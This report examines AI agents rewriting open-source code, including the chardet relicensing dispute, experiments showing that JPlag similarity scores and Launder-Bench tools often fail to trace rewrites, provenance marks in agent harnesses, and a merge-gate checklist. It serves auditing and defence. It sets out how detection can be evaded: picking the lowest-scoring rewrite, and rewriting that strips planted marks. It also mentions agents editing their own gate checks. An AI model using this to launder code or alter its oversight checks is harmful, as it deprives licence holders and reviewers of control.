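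Other critics object to the name. In ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, Luka Kladaric argues that an independent program should not appear as the next version of the program it claims to be independent of. Blanchard replies that a new name would have left most users on the slower version for years. The programmer Armin Ronacher welcomes the rewrite and regards the name as the only thing the new code carries over. The name is weak evidence of where the code came from, but it determines how users receive the code.

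Another worry is that anyone could use the same method to remove a licence from any open-source project. Blanchard considers this legitimate, arguing that programmers have long reimplemented existing software and that AI has made doing so practical for individuals. None of the court cases he cites involved an AI-assisted rewrite.

### Developments since March 2026

Fontana raised a separate problem on Fedora's legal mailing list, which is that it is unclear what an MIT licence on AI-written code means if copyright doesn't protect that code. Blanchard responded by switching to 0BSD, which doesn't require a copyright notice. The release note for version 7.0.0 has since been reworded to match (chardet, 2026). In the same discussion, chardet's Fedora packager said that the distribution could stay on version 6 for quite a while.

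A more independent audit may follow. Bradley Kuhn (bkuhn) of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports and enforces open-source licences, wrote that he was leading an analysis of the case. He said it would take a long time and that the organisation would publish the results. He advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime.

The project has kept developing the new code. chardet's *Changelog* lists version 7.6.0 on 14 August, and most of its recent entries include the note "via Claude". An audit of version 7.0.0 doesn't cover these later changes, so someone assessing a current release would need to repeat the comparison and ask for the newer transcripts.

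Other projects have faced similar disputes. In November, Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reported that Asahi Linux, a project to run Linux on Apple computers, had moved from the MIT licence to the GPL after finding what it regarded as AI-assisted licence laundering. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) describes how a developer used Claude Opus 5.5 to build early replacements for seven Adobe programs, and predicts lawsuits over such software.

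## What a low similarity score says about a rewrite

The similarity scores for chardet 7 come from a single rewrite, so they don't show what a second attempt would have scored. They also don't show how low a score can get when an agent has the original code in its workspace throughout. Moumoula and colleagues measured both in November 2026 by having coding agents rewrite six copyleft Python projects, whose licences require modified versions to keep the same terms. Most of the ground-up rewrites got low scores even though the agents had the originals, and repeats of the same rewrite often got very different scores.

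### How the experiment worked

Every rewrite went through the same steps:

1. The agent received a copy of the project with a fixed instruction to rewrite it, and edited the files in place.
2. Behavioural tests ran the rewrite on five or six cases.
3. If a test failed, the agent tried to repair its code.
4. JPlag compared the finished rewrite with the original.

JPlag finds the share of each program that matches the other, and the score is the unweighted average of the two shares. An operator sent the agent the fixed instructions and told it to continue when it stopped, but nobody edited the code by hand. None of the instructions was to evade a licence.

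Moumoula and colleagues counted a score below 25% as low. This working threshold has no legal meaning, so they also report results for 15% and 30%.

The 69 rewrites come from two experiments. In one, five language models each rewrote Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swapping tool, under three instructions: keep the project's layout, change its programming paradigm, or redesign it from scratch. This gave 15 rewrites. In the other, three of these models each redesigned all six projects from scratch three times, which gave 54. Below, a "setup" is one model working on one project in this larger experiment, so there were 18 setups.

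### Cost and scores

The agents rewrote the code quickly. They produced 15 versions of Deep-Live-Cam, which has 5,787 lines of code, and the first drafts took a median of 18 minutes. Fourteen drafts failed the tests, but the agents repaired them in about another 15 minutes, and all 15 then passed.

The median similarity score was 64% when the agent was told to keep the layout, 51% when told to change the paradigm and 22% when told to start from scratch. JPlag therefore still detects many rewrites that follow the original's structure. These 15 rewrites include only one run for each model and instruction, so they can't show which model's rewrites differ most from the original.

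In the larger experiment, 42 of the 54 ground-up rewrites scored below 25%, and 34 of those 42 also passed the tests.

| Project | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Below 25% | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam | 1.8% | 9.1% | 29.4% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Algo | 2.2% | 6.8% | 48.2% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| AgenticSeek | 5.7% | 14.0% | 28.3% | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| ChatTTS | 9.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
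| PDFMathTranslate | 4.8% | 11.1% | 19.0% | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Heretic | 5.5% | 26.0% | 80.4% | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

Six rewrites scored below 5%. In their 2000 report on JPlag, Prechelt and colleagues wrote that a similarity of 0% or 5% "clearly is no plagiarism". A score that low no longer rules out plagiarism, because an agent can restructure a whole project in half an hour.

A rewrite that passes the tests may not fully replace the original. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the original projects and 5% to 84% of the lines in the rewrites. An agent could have dropped a feature that no test used, which would also lower the similarity score because JPlag would have less of the original to match. In the smaller experiment, Gemini's three versions of Deep-Live-Cam had only 1,673 to 2,912 lines and scored between 8% and 22%. But long rewrites can score low too. One of Qwen's versions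 scored 14.7% with 9,648 lines, far more than the original.

The choice of projects matters too. All six have fewer than 15,000 lines, and five are applications built on machine-learning libraries, so much of their code calls those libraries' functions. A library whose value lies in its own algorithms, such as chardet, may be harder to rewrite without leaving traces of the original.

### The same setup, run again

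Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote Algo three times with the same instruction, and the similarity scores were 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Someone who saw only one of these scores would suspect copying from the 48.2% but might conclude from the 2.2% that the agent had never opened the original.

Comparing the differences within setups with the differences between them can show how much of the variation comes from repetition. In a hypothetical example, a second model might have rewritten Algo with scores of 5.7%, 9.7% and 13.7%.

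```text
                    Scores                Average
Claude Haiku 4.5    48.2    2.2   38.7    29.7
Second model         5.7    9.7   13.7     9.7
All six runs                              19.7
```

- **Within the setups.** Subtract each setup's average from its own scores, square the results and add them up. For Claude this gives 18.5² + 27.5² + 9.0² = 1,179.5, and for the second model 4² + 0² + 4² = 32. The total is 1,211.5.
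- **Between the setups.** Each setup's average is 10 points away from the overall average. Counted once for each of the six runs, this gives 6 × 10² = 600.

Differences between repeated runs of the same thing account for 1,211.5 / (1,211.5 + 600), or 67%, of the variance, even though the two models' averages differ by 20 points.

In the real data, repetition accounted for 61% of the variation, the project for 14%, the model for 0.1%, and particular combinations of project and model for the other 25%. The 39% not due to repetition may also be mostly chance, because averages of three runs differ by luck too. If neither the project nor the model had any influence, repetition would account for about 68% on average in an experiment of this size: (54 − 18) / (54 − 1). Moumoula and colleagues found no detectable effect of either, though three repeats are too few to rule out an effect.

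In 7 of the 18 setups, the three repeats fell on both sides of the 25% threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, since the same thing happened in 12 setups at 15% and in 5 at 30%.

Scores varied between repetitions partly because the agent chose a different architecture each time, and rewrites from the same setup differed in size by a factor of up to 4.6. The repair step also changed some scores a lot. On Algo, the scores of three rewrites dropped by 33 to 66 points because the agent restructured the code again while fixing it. One version of Heretic went from 11.2% to 80.4%, and the result still contained files from the original. Neither Heretic nor the repair step explains the whole effect. Repetition still accounted for 52% of the variance without Heretic, and for 54% with the scores from before the repair step.

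Agents vary in this way on other tasks too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times with the same setup. The typical spread within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst averages. When they compared pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

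Because scores vary between attempts, a publisher can choose which rewrite to release. All 18 setups produced at least one rewrite that scored below 25% in three attempts, and 16 of them produced one that also passed the tests. A published score may therefore be the lowest of several, and the other scores can't be found from the code.

### Scores of unrelated and independent programs

JPlag rarely gives exactly 0%, even for programs with nothing in common. Moumoula and colleagues compared rewrites of different projects with each other and found a median similarity of 3.0% and a maximum of 10.5%. Of the 54 ground-up rewrites, 22 scored no higher than 10.5% against their own original, so their JPlag scores can't distinguish the original from unrelated code. The low scores for chardet 7 fall in the same range.

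A similar overlap occurs in much smaller programs. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, report that three detection tools gave some plagiarised student programs similarity scores low enough to overlap with those of unrelated programs.

Independent programs for the same task also usually share little text. For *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010) asked students to write a function that validates email addresses, with tutors supervising to prevent copying. 109 solutions passed the same tests. Even with settings too lenient for everyday use, the more successful of two clone detectors matched fewer than 1% of the pairs in full and fewer than 10% in part. For *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different*, Wagner et al. (2016) repeated the comparison with 2,800 contest programs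 in Java and C. They found no pair whose complete files were similar, and a partial match in fewer than 16% of pairs.

A low similarity score is normal for a program written independently, but it's also common when an agent that had the original rewrote it from scratch.

### Imports and distinctive facts

Other traces might reveal a rewrite's source when its text doesn't. For each original, Moumoula and colleagues listed the outside libraries it imports and a fingerprint of facts about its code that are rare among the six projects, such as particular names and constants. They then measured how much of each list the rewrites had kept.

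For comparison, the researchers used the other five originals as unrelated code. For each project, one researcher also wrote a control, a new program for the same task, based on a description of what it should do and with a different layout and different names. Each control had to pass the behavioural tests and score 0% in JPlag.

| Program compared with the original | Imports kept | Whole fingerprint kept | Single facts in the fingerprint kept |
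|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' rewrites | 54% | 48% | 45% |
| Unrelated projects | 10% | 13% | not reported |
| Controls for the same task | 54% | not reported | 50% |

Of the 42 rewrites that scored below 25% in JPlag, 93% kept more of the fingerprint than any unrelated project did, but the controls kept about as much of it as the rewrites. A face-swapping tool imports OpenCV, InsightFace and ONNX Runtime whoever writes it, so these imports indicate the task rather than the source.

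#### What AUC measures

Moumoula and colleagues use a number called AUC, short for "area under the curve", to summarise how well each trace separates rewrites from controls. For a medical test, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a higher test value than a randomly chosen healthy person (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*). An AUC of 1 means the test separates the groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

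Here the rewrites take the place of the patients. The six controls kept 17.8%, 42.9%, 44.0%, 48.0%, 71.1% and 74.1% of the single facts. A rewrite that kept 46% would score higher than three of the six controls, a share of 0.5. The AUC is the average of this share over all 54 rewrites, which takes 324 comparisons.

The AUC was 0.40 for single facts, meaning the rewrites scored higher than the controls in only about 130 of the 324 comparisons, and 0.45 for imports. Both are slightly worse than guessing, but the estimates are rough because there were only six controls. The 95% intervals run from 0.15 to 0.67 for facts and from 0.28 to 0.65 for imports. A weak signal could exist, but even an AUC of 0.67 would be poor for a merge gate.

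#### The wrong comparison group

A test can look excellent because its comparison group is too easy to tell apart from the patients. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki give the example of a test for Alzheimer's disease that doctors would use on people with memory problems. A trial that compares Alzheimer's patients with healthy people gives a badly biased estimate of the test's false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which trials that recruited patients and controls separately tended to overstate a test's performance threefold.

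Testing a similarity tool on unrelated code is like testing a medical diagnostic on healthy volunteers. A reviewer who suspects a rewrite already knows that the two programs do the same job, so the tool has to determine whether one was derived from the other or written independently. If a vendor reports a low false-positive rate, a team should ask whether the harmless cases included independently written programs that do the same job. *Launder-Bench* also uses independent projects from the same field as its reference.

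#### How good the controls are

The controls are the weakest part of the study. Their author had read the original projects and drew on them to write the descriptions and the tests. The controls are therefore not strictly independent implementations, and some facts may have carried over from memory. That would make the controls look more like the originals and hide a real difference. The 0% requirement may have had the opposite effect by pushing the author away from natural choices.

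The author also extended the controls after seeing the first results, because the early versions were much shorter than the rewrites. For Deep-Live-Cam, this raised the control's share of single facts from 33.2% to 44.0%. The rewrites kept 41.5% on average, which is more than the shorter control but less than the extended one.

Algo is an exception, with 49.3% for the rewrites and 17.8% for the control. Part of the gap exists because the control leaves out the code that sets up remote servers. But the rewrites also kept 25.8 percentage points more than the control in the one module that both cover. Distinctive facts might therefore help with some projects. Finding out which ones would take several programmers who had never seen the originals.

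The argument about imports doesn't depend on the controls, since anyone can check which libraries a task requires. But six control programs by one author aren't enough to establish that the other facts carry no signal.

### Reading a score in a review

A rough calculation shows that a low score is only weak evidence that a program was written without access to the original. In the experiment, 78% of the ground-up rewrites scored below 25% even though the original was available. If programs written without access always score below 25%, a low score is 1 / 0.78, or about 1.3, times as likely without access as with it. A reviewer who began by considering access and no access equally likely should then put the chance of no access at 56%. If the publisher picked the lowest-scoring of three attempts, even this small shift disappears, because every setup in the study produced a low score within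 three attempts.

A high score is more informative than a low one. If we also assume that 2% of independent programs reach 25%, compared with 22% of rewrites, then a high score is about eleven times as likely with access as without it. That raises the chance of access from 50% to 92%. Real rates will vary by task.

A high similarity score is a reason to read the matching passages for signs of copying, though they may turn out to be standard code or, as in the Heretic case, leftover files. A low score doesn't rule out access to the original, and leaves a reviewer about as unsure of it as before.

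Moumoula and colleagues had no agents work from a description alone, so nobody knows what the same agents would have scored without the originals. *code_transformed* (2025) tested older models on small contest problems and found that models shown a human solution wrote code closer to it than models given only the problem description. Access to the original may therefore raise similarity on average, but a single score can't show whether an agent had access.

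A team could test this for its own project by running the agent repeatedly with and without access to the original. Scores from repeated runs of one setup had a standard deviation of 13.2 points, so the team would need roughly 27 runs with access and 27 without to reliably detect an average difference of 10 points. The test would show how access usually affects the score, but not whether the agent had access when it wrote the version under review.

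When someone offers a low score as evidence that a rewrite is independent, a reviewer should ask how many versions the agent produced and how the publisher chose this one. It also helps to know whether the score is the average of the two shares or the larger of them. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 fell below 25% when scored by the average and 35 when scored by the larger share.

The session's instructions, log and workspace contents are more useful evidence than a similarity score. In this study, only these records showed that the agents had the originals. A team that wants an independent replacement for a library can start the agent in a clean room that contains only a description and tests, and keep the log. Even then, the agent may recall the library's code from training.

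## Whether a full rewrite can be traced to its source

When an agent has rewritten a library or a protected module, a reviewer may want to know whether the new program behaves like the old one and whether it was derived from the old one. These questions need different evidence. Running both programs shows something about their behaviour, but derivation depends on how the new program was written.

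### Comparing behaviour

No tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. This follows from a more general result. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves that if a property concerns what programs do, rather than how their code looks, and some programs have it while others don't, no tool can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Behaves like check_limit" is such a property, since some functions have it and others don't.

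The underlying reason is the halting problem: no tool can decide for every program whether it ever finishes. Suppose someone had a perfect equivalence checker. To find out whether a program p finishes, they could put it in front of the payment check:

```python
def check_limit_2(amount):
    p()
    check_limit(amount)
```

Here p only computes something and throws the result away. If p finishes, check_limit_2 accepts and rejects the same transfers as check_limit. If p runs forever, check_limit_2 never returns a result. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore be used to determine whether p finishes, for any p. That is impossible, so a perfect equivalence checker can't exist.

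This doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) reports that researchers believe equivalence is easier to prove in practice when two programs are closely related. Agents can now write such proofs. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 189 functions in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. For 156 of them, the agents wrote a faster version and a proof that it returns the same result for every input. One new version replaced an exponentially slow search with a lookup table.

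That success rate doesn't apply to a rewrite that already exists. The agents wrote the code and the proof together, so they could abandon a version that was too hard to prove. The proofs also don't cover effects such as network calls, and someone would first have to translate a Python service into Lean.

#### What testing can establish

For most teams, the practical method is differential fuzzing, which runs both programs on many generated inputs and compares the results. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Python and Java. A language model writes a generator that produces valid inputs, such as sorted lists for a search function. The tool checks the generator, then varies the inputs to reach as many branches of both programs as it can. By default, it stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds. The score is the share of inputs on which both programs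 give the same output or both fail.

If two programs give different results on even one input, they are not equivalent. DIFUZZI runs every such input before reporting it, so all its counterexamples were real in a test on 500 pairs of programs. It caught 92% of the non-equivalent pairs in which a person or model had written a separate solution. Three language models judged the same kind of pair by reading the code. They caught 51% to 82% of the non-equivalent pairs, and 11% to 86% of their counterexamples were real.

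Agreement on every input is weaker evidence. If two functions differ on one input in a thousand, 1,000 random inputs have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of all missing the difference. After 1,000 agreements, a team can be 95% confident only that the functions differ on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way. Steering the inputs towards new branches improves the odds of finding a difference, but the 0.3% could still include every transfer by one rare customer type. For check_limit and transfer_allowed, a team should add inputs by hand, such as 10,000 and 10,001 for each customer type.

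DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed output, so it would not detect that a rewrite no longer writes a log file. It would also report a difference when check_limit raises an error and transfer_allowed returns false, although both reject the transfer. A short wrapper that turns each result into "accepted" or "rejected" solves this second problem.

Human labels are not a safe substitute for running the code. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, used a formal checker on EqBench, a collection of program pairs labeled for equivalence, and found nine pairs wrongly labeled as equivalent.

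### What behaviour can't settle

Suppose two agents receive the same task. One opens payments/limits.py and the other doesn't, but both write the same six lines. Any tool that compares code or behaviour must give both results the same score, although only one derives from the module. A proof that the new code is equivalent to check_limit wouldn't help, since it would hold for both.

The code can still provide evidence about its history if a reviewer compares it with independent programs for the same job.

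Tracing a rewrite also requires a definition of "derived". *Launder-Bench* counts a program written from a description as derived if someone extracted that description from the original, even if the programmer never saw the original's code. It counts a program written from a public task description as independent. Under this definition, the classic clean-room copy of the IBM PC's software is also derived. The benchmark records whether a program is technically derived, not who owns it or whether it infringes a licence.

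### A benchmark of 282 rewritten repositories

*Launder-Bench*, published in November 2026, tests whether tools can trace rewrites of whole repositories to the originals. A coding agent that mostly used GPT-5.6-Sol rebuilt 199 Python and 83 Java projects in Python, Java or JavaScript from descriptions of their behaviour. Unlike the agents in the experiment with 69 rewrites, it didn't have the original code while it wrote.

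The researchers ran each original and its rewrite on the same inputs. They kept a rewrite only if at least half of its outputs matched the original's exactly, and 62% of the rewrites in the benchmark matched on every input.

The benchmark has two tasks:

- **Pairs.** A tool scores 1,128 pairs of an original and its rewrite, four for each original. It also scores pairs of a rewrite and an independent project from the same field. A good tool gives the derived pairs higher scores.
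- **Attribution.** For each of 229 rewrites, a tool ranks 20 candidate projects. One is the true source, and some of the others are independent projects from the same field. The tool may also decline to name a source.

#### The reference band

Two web frameworks resemble each other more than a web framework resembles a chess program, so a fixed threshold would treat some fields unfairly. The benchmark instead computes a reference band for each original and each tool, equal to the highest similarity between the original and any independent project chosen for comparison. A rewrite counts as a match only if its similarity to the original is above that band.

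Here is an invented example with a date library, five independent date libraries and a suspected rewrite:

```text
                   Similarity to    Similarity to
                   the original     the rewrite
Original                -               0.88
Independent A          0.90             0.85
Independent B          0.86             0.81
Independent C          0.83             0.84
Independent D          0.78             0.74
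Independent E          0.71             0.70
```

The original ranks first in the right-hand column, with the rewrite's highest score of 0.88. The match doesn't count, though, because 0.88 is below the band of 0.90, which comes from the left-hand column. Library A resembles the original more closely than the rewrite does, even though it has no connection with the original. A rewrite that scored 0.93 would pass, and if the original also ranked first, the result would count as calibrated attribution under the benchmark.

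A raw similarity score can be misleading. CodeBERT gave the cryptography library jwcrypto and its rewrite a similarity of 0.9956, but an independent project in the same field had scored 0.9958, which set the band for jwcrypto.

A score above the band doesn't prove that code was derived from the original either. A sixth independent library about as close to the original as the other five would have a one-in-six chance of scoring higher than all of them. The band also depends heavily on which projects the researchers chose. When they removed the closest project from each comparison group for one tool, the number of derived pairs above the band rose from 46 to 71 out of 417, but false matches also rose, from 255 to 354 out of 2,037.

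#### Results

AUROC is the same measure as AUC. On the pairs task, it is the probability that a derived pair gets a higher score than a pair without shared origin, and 0.5 is chance. The table lists the five strongest of the eight tools that could process the whole benchmark:

| Tool | AUROC | True source ranked first | Calibrated attribution | Derived pairs above the band | Other pairs above the band |
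|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.66 | 22% | 1% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.59 | 9% | 2% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| CodeBERT | 0.58 | 6% | 1% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| Syntax comparison | 0.56 | 5% | 1% | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.49 | 5% | 0% | 4.4% | 0.7% |

UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT are models that turn code into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning. A random ranking of 20 candidates would put the true source first 5% of the time, and only UniXcoder's rate was clearly higher.

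For UniXcoder, derived pairs passed the band about six times as often as the others, so a reviewer could give some weight to a pass. But nearly 98% of the derived pairs didn't pass, so a failure to pass is almost no evidence of where the code came from.

Java projects rewritten in Java were the easiest to trace. UniXcoder's AUROC for them was 0.83, but only 9% of the derived pairs passed the band. GraphCodeBERT accepted half of the derived pairs in this group and 24% of the others. Most of the rewrites that any tool caught were small utility libraries whose public interfaces use standard terms such as Duration.

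#### Why first place is weaker than proof

A tool that ranks possible sources always puts one first, even when the true source isn't on the list. A small test with 20 queries set a minimum score for naming a source. When the true source was on the list, CodeBERT named it in none of the 20 queries and UniXcoder in one. When the true source was removed, CodeBERT still named a wrong project in five queries and UniXcoder in two.

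Ranking also becomes less accurate as the list of candidates grows. When the other candidates were drawn at random, UniXcoder put the true source first 84% of the time in a list of two, 42% in a list of 20, and 7% in a list of all 1,382 available projects. List length does not change how similar the rewrite is to its source, but a longer list is more likely to contain another project that is more similar to the rewrite. When a vendor reports how often a tool finds the right source, a team should ask how many candidates there were and how many came from the same field as the source.

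Much of the similarity that remains after a rewrite comes from the task. The researchers found that a median of 53% of the word overlap between originals and rewrites came from words in the descriptions and tests of the required behaviour. Any program that does the job may need those words.

The same problem occurs with short fragments. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes SourceTracker, which searches a model's training data for the source of generated code. Many of the snippets it retrieved were very similar to the labelled source but were not the source itself. Such a snippet may help a reviewer find a relevant licence, but it doesn't establish which file the model learned from.

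#### With and without the source

For 29 projects, *Launder-Bench* compared agents that rewrote the source code directly with agents that had only a statement of purpose and recorded inputs and outputs. On all seven measures, the code from agents with the source was typically closer to the original.

But only 15 of the 29 rewrites by agents that had the source ran, and the median among those 15 passed 18% of the checks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how similar a working rewrite would be to the source.

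It does show how similar two programs can be when neither is derived from the other. Pairs of programs that agents wrote separately from the same inputs and outputs had a median word-frequency similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.17 for direct rewrites and their originals.

#### Limits of the tools and the test

The results for five established clone detectors cover only part of the benchmark. SourcererCC and MSCCD could read about a third of the 1,128 derived pairs. StoneDetector, TACC and Oreo work only on Java and could read 60 to 63. TACC had the best attribution rate of any tool, ranking the true source first in 31% of its queries, but it had only 16. The detectors also report matching regions of code rather than scores for whole repositories, so the researchers had to convert their output. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, but these figures shouldn't be used to rank them against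 UniXcoder.

The "syntax comparison" in the table is a simplified stand-in for a detector called TreeCen, so its result is little evidence of how well TreeCen itself would perform. The test did not include JPlag.

The rewrites are also much smaller than the originals, with a median of about 1% of their size, because they reproduce only the tested behaviour. A team that finds a rewrite of an entire library may have more to compare. But size alone doesn't explain the poor results. When the researchers limited 88 comparisons to the parts of the original that the tests used, UniXcoder's scores passed the band in five of them, up from none.

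The agents had to remove leftover names from some of the rewrites, so ordinary rewrites may be easier to trace. The comparison projects might also have hidden connections to the originals, since the researchers screened them only for close resemblance. This screening can't explain the low attribution rates, because excluding a similar project can only lower the band.

### Marks planted beforehand

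An owner can make copied code easier to trace by planting a mark in it beforehand, a harmless detail that they can recognise later. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such marks survive automatic rewriting of copied agent harnesses, including their prompts and tool code. In the paper's scenario, somebody runs a leaked harness through an optimiser, which uses a model to rewrite the files repeatedly and keeps versions that do better on a set of tasks. Neither the rewriting nor the selection is aimed at removing the mark.

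#### A mark in the order of a table

The researchers put their mark in a table that an agent uses in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The table lists the places where each object is usually found. When places are almost equally likely, a secret key decides their order. For an apple, the table might list the side table before the fridge.

This design makes the table worth keeping during optimisation, because the table raised the agent's success rate from 83.6% to 88.2%. The order of near-equal places made no measurable difference, so it could encode the key without making the agent perform worse.

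The owner can check for the mark without seeing the code. They run the suspected copy on at least 40 games, record the order in which the agent searches places, and compare it with the order their key predicts. The mark counts as detected if the owner's key fits better than nearly all of 199 other keys.

#### What survived

The mark was detectable in 62 of 76 copies whose marked file the optimiser had changed, or 82%. The result depended mostly on the model that did the rewriting:

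| Optimiser | Rewriting model | Copies with a detectable mark |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama-3.3-70B | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |

The six losses with gpt-oss-120b happened because the model abbreviated the table with a comment saying that the rest was unchanged, and GEPA saved the abbreviated text as the new file.

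Older marks did worse. KGW, a statistical pattern in word choice, disappeared from all 12 prompts that GEPA rewrote. AgentMark survived in 5 of 12 copies, or in 9 of 12 when all its code was in one file. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which marks hidden in variable names and interchangeable code patterns survived rewriting by a language model in at most 1.6% of cases.

False alarms were rare. The test flagged programs that had never carried the mark in 1 of 1,400 trials. It flagged harnesses built separately from the same public games in 35 of 6,268 trials. It never flagged these harnesses when the researchers compared the owner's key with 100,000 others under a stricter threshold.

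#### Who can use a mark

Only someone who planted a mark before the copying can use it. They also need a record of the key dated before the release, so nobody can accuse them of choosing a key to fit the suspect. A team that finds unexplained third-party code in its own repository usually has no such key. It would have to ask the library's owner, who may never have planted a mark.

A team can compare files directly with its own protected modules, so it rarely needs a mark for them. The method also wouldn't suit check_limit, because a transfer is either above the limit or not, so there are no equally good alternatives to select between with a key.

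The positive result also comes from one game and one kind of table. In a second environment, which simulates telephone support, all 38 edits that GEPA accepted to the file containing the marked checklist changed the checklist. The mark was detectable in only one copy, and GEPA hadn't changed the checklist in that copy.

A missing mark doesn't show that the code is independent. Someone who knows how the mark works can remove it with no measurable loss, and ordinary clean-up may remove it by accident. When the researchers asked for more general tools or less hard-coded data, Qwen3.6 dropped the table in 75% to 100% of rewrites and gpt-6-luna dropped it every time.

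Qwen3.6 often deleted data that looked arbitrary, particularly a version of the table written as bare numbers. Adding an ordinary comment explaining where the numbers came from reduced losses from 20 of 68 accepted edits to 6 of 50. A similar note beside vendored code may protect its record of origin, though the study didn't test this.

### The harms that survive a rewrite

A reviewer can often decide what to do about a rewrite without knowing its source, because only some of the harms depend on it.

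| Harm | What a rewrite does to it | Whether the source matters |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | A flaw may disappear, remain or give way to a new one | It tells the reviewer which advisories to check |
| Missed updates | They continue, since fixes to the original don't reach the new code | It tells the team whose fixes to follow |
| Licence duties | They may remain if the new code contains protected parts of the original | Yes |
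| Unreviewed behaviour | It remains until someone reviews the new code | No |

#### Change C

For Change C, it doesn't matter whether the agent adapted transfer_allowed from check_limit or had never seen the old function. Either way, if transfer_allowed accepts a transfer of 25,000 that check_limit would have rejected, the money leaves the account. Once the caller check has flagged the change, the payments team can decide whether the new function is acceptable.

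To help with that decision, a program can compare the two functions' behaviour, but the team has to choose what should stay the same. Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three standards:

- **Full equivalence** requires both versions to finish on the same inputs and return the same results everywhere, including any existing bugs.
- **Partial equivalence** requires the same results only for inputs on which the old version finishes.
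- **Conditional equivalence** requires the same results only where the old version already had some desired property. The new version may differ elsewhere, which leaves room for a bug fix.

Requiring full equivalence would be too strict if the payments team wanted lower ceilings for some customers. The team could instead require that transfer_allowed reject every transfer that check_limit rejects. A fuzzer can look for exceptions, and a single one, such as an accepted transfer of 25,000, shows that the new function breaks this rule.

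If no exception turns up, the new function still needs an owner who will adjust it whenever the payments team changes MAX_TRANSFER.

#### A rewritten library

Suppose example-dates 2.4.1 has a known flaw: its parser takes minutes to process a long, malformed date, so an attacker can block the service. An agent's rewrite could turn out in several ways.

A full rewrite can remove the original code's flaw. The new parser may read the date in a single pass, which removes the slow search. Chardet 7's switch to Python's built-in decoder would likewise have removed any error in the byte-sequence tables it replaced.

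**The rewrite repeats the flaw.** The agent may use the same slow search pattern, either because it read the original or because the pattern is a common choice. Tests based on the original can also preserve errors. If the old library accepts 30 February and a test records that as the expected result, the rewrite must accept that date to pass. Proving that the rewrite is fully equivalent to the old version would also prove that it has the same error.

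Such a proof does not cover the slow parser's speed, because two functions can return the same results at very different speeds. Ye and colleagues rely on this to make programs faster, but an equivalent rewrite could also be slower.

Li and colleagues point out that whatever lets a mark survive a rewrite could also preserve malicious code. They cite an experiment in which a malicious component persisted through 8 to 21 generations of agents that rewrote their own code.

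**The rewrite adds a new flaw.** For example, the new code may fail to reject month 13. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs without changing what they do. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the results behaved differently. The existing tests missed about 22% of these, or 202 of all 3,538 rewrites (5.7%).

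The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, are old. Current agents probably make fewer mistakes on such short programs, but they still make some on larger ones. *Launder-Bench* tried new inputs on 12 of the rewrites, and 60 of 63 results matched the original's. One rewrite of the data-processing library dask rejected a valid input and returned a list in reverse order. Ye and colleagues cite an audit of GPU programs that found errors in 39.5% of those an automatic optimiser had accepted. All of these changes in behaviour passed the checks in place, though such changes are not always security flaws.

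A vulnerability scanner won't distinguish these outcomes, but a reviewer who knows or suspects which library the agent replaced can read that library's past advisories and run the tests its maintainers added with each fix on the agent's code. With example-dates, the reviewer would give the new parser the long, malformed date and time it. This takes a few minutes and works even if nobody finds out whether the agent had read the original.

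## Combining the checks before a change is merged

Each check for copied code misses some kinds of copying, so a merge gate needs several. The gate should order them by how much time and compute each one takes and how certain its result is. That certainty also determines whether the gate blocks the change, sends it back to the agent with a request for a declaration, or refers it to a person.

| Step | Check | Response to a finding |
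|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manifest, lockfile and path rules | Block, or call the owners of the file |
| 2 | Edits to the gate's own thresholds, exceptions and tests | Call the people who own the gate |
| 3 | Hash of each changed file against the protected files | Block |
| 4 | Hash of each declared third-party file against its release | Block until a recorded patch explains the difference |
| 5 | Search for third-party code in the added lines | Ask the agent for a declaration |
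| 6 | Tests of protected decisions, such as a transfer of 10,001 | Block |
| 7 | Caller check for protected functions | Call the owners of the function |
| 8 | Similarity to protected files, with the log of what the agent read | Call a person if the score exceeds the threshold |

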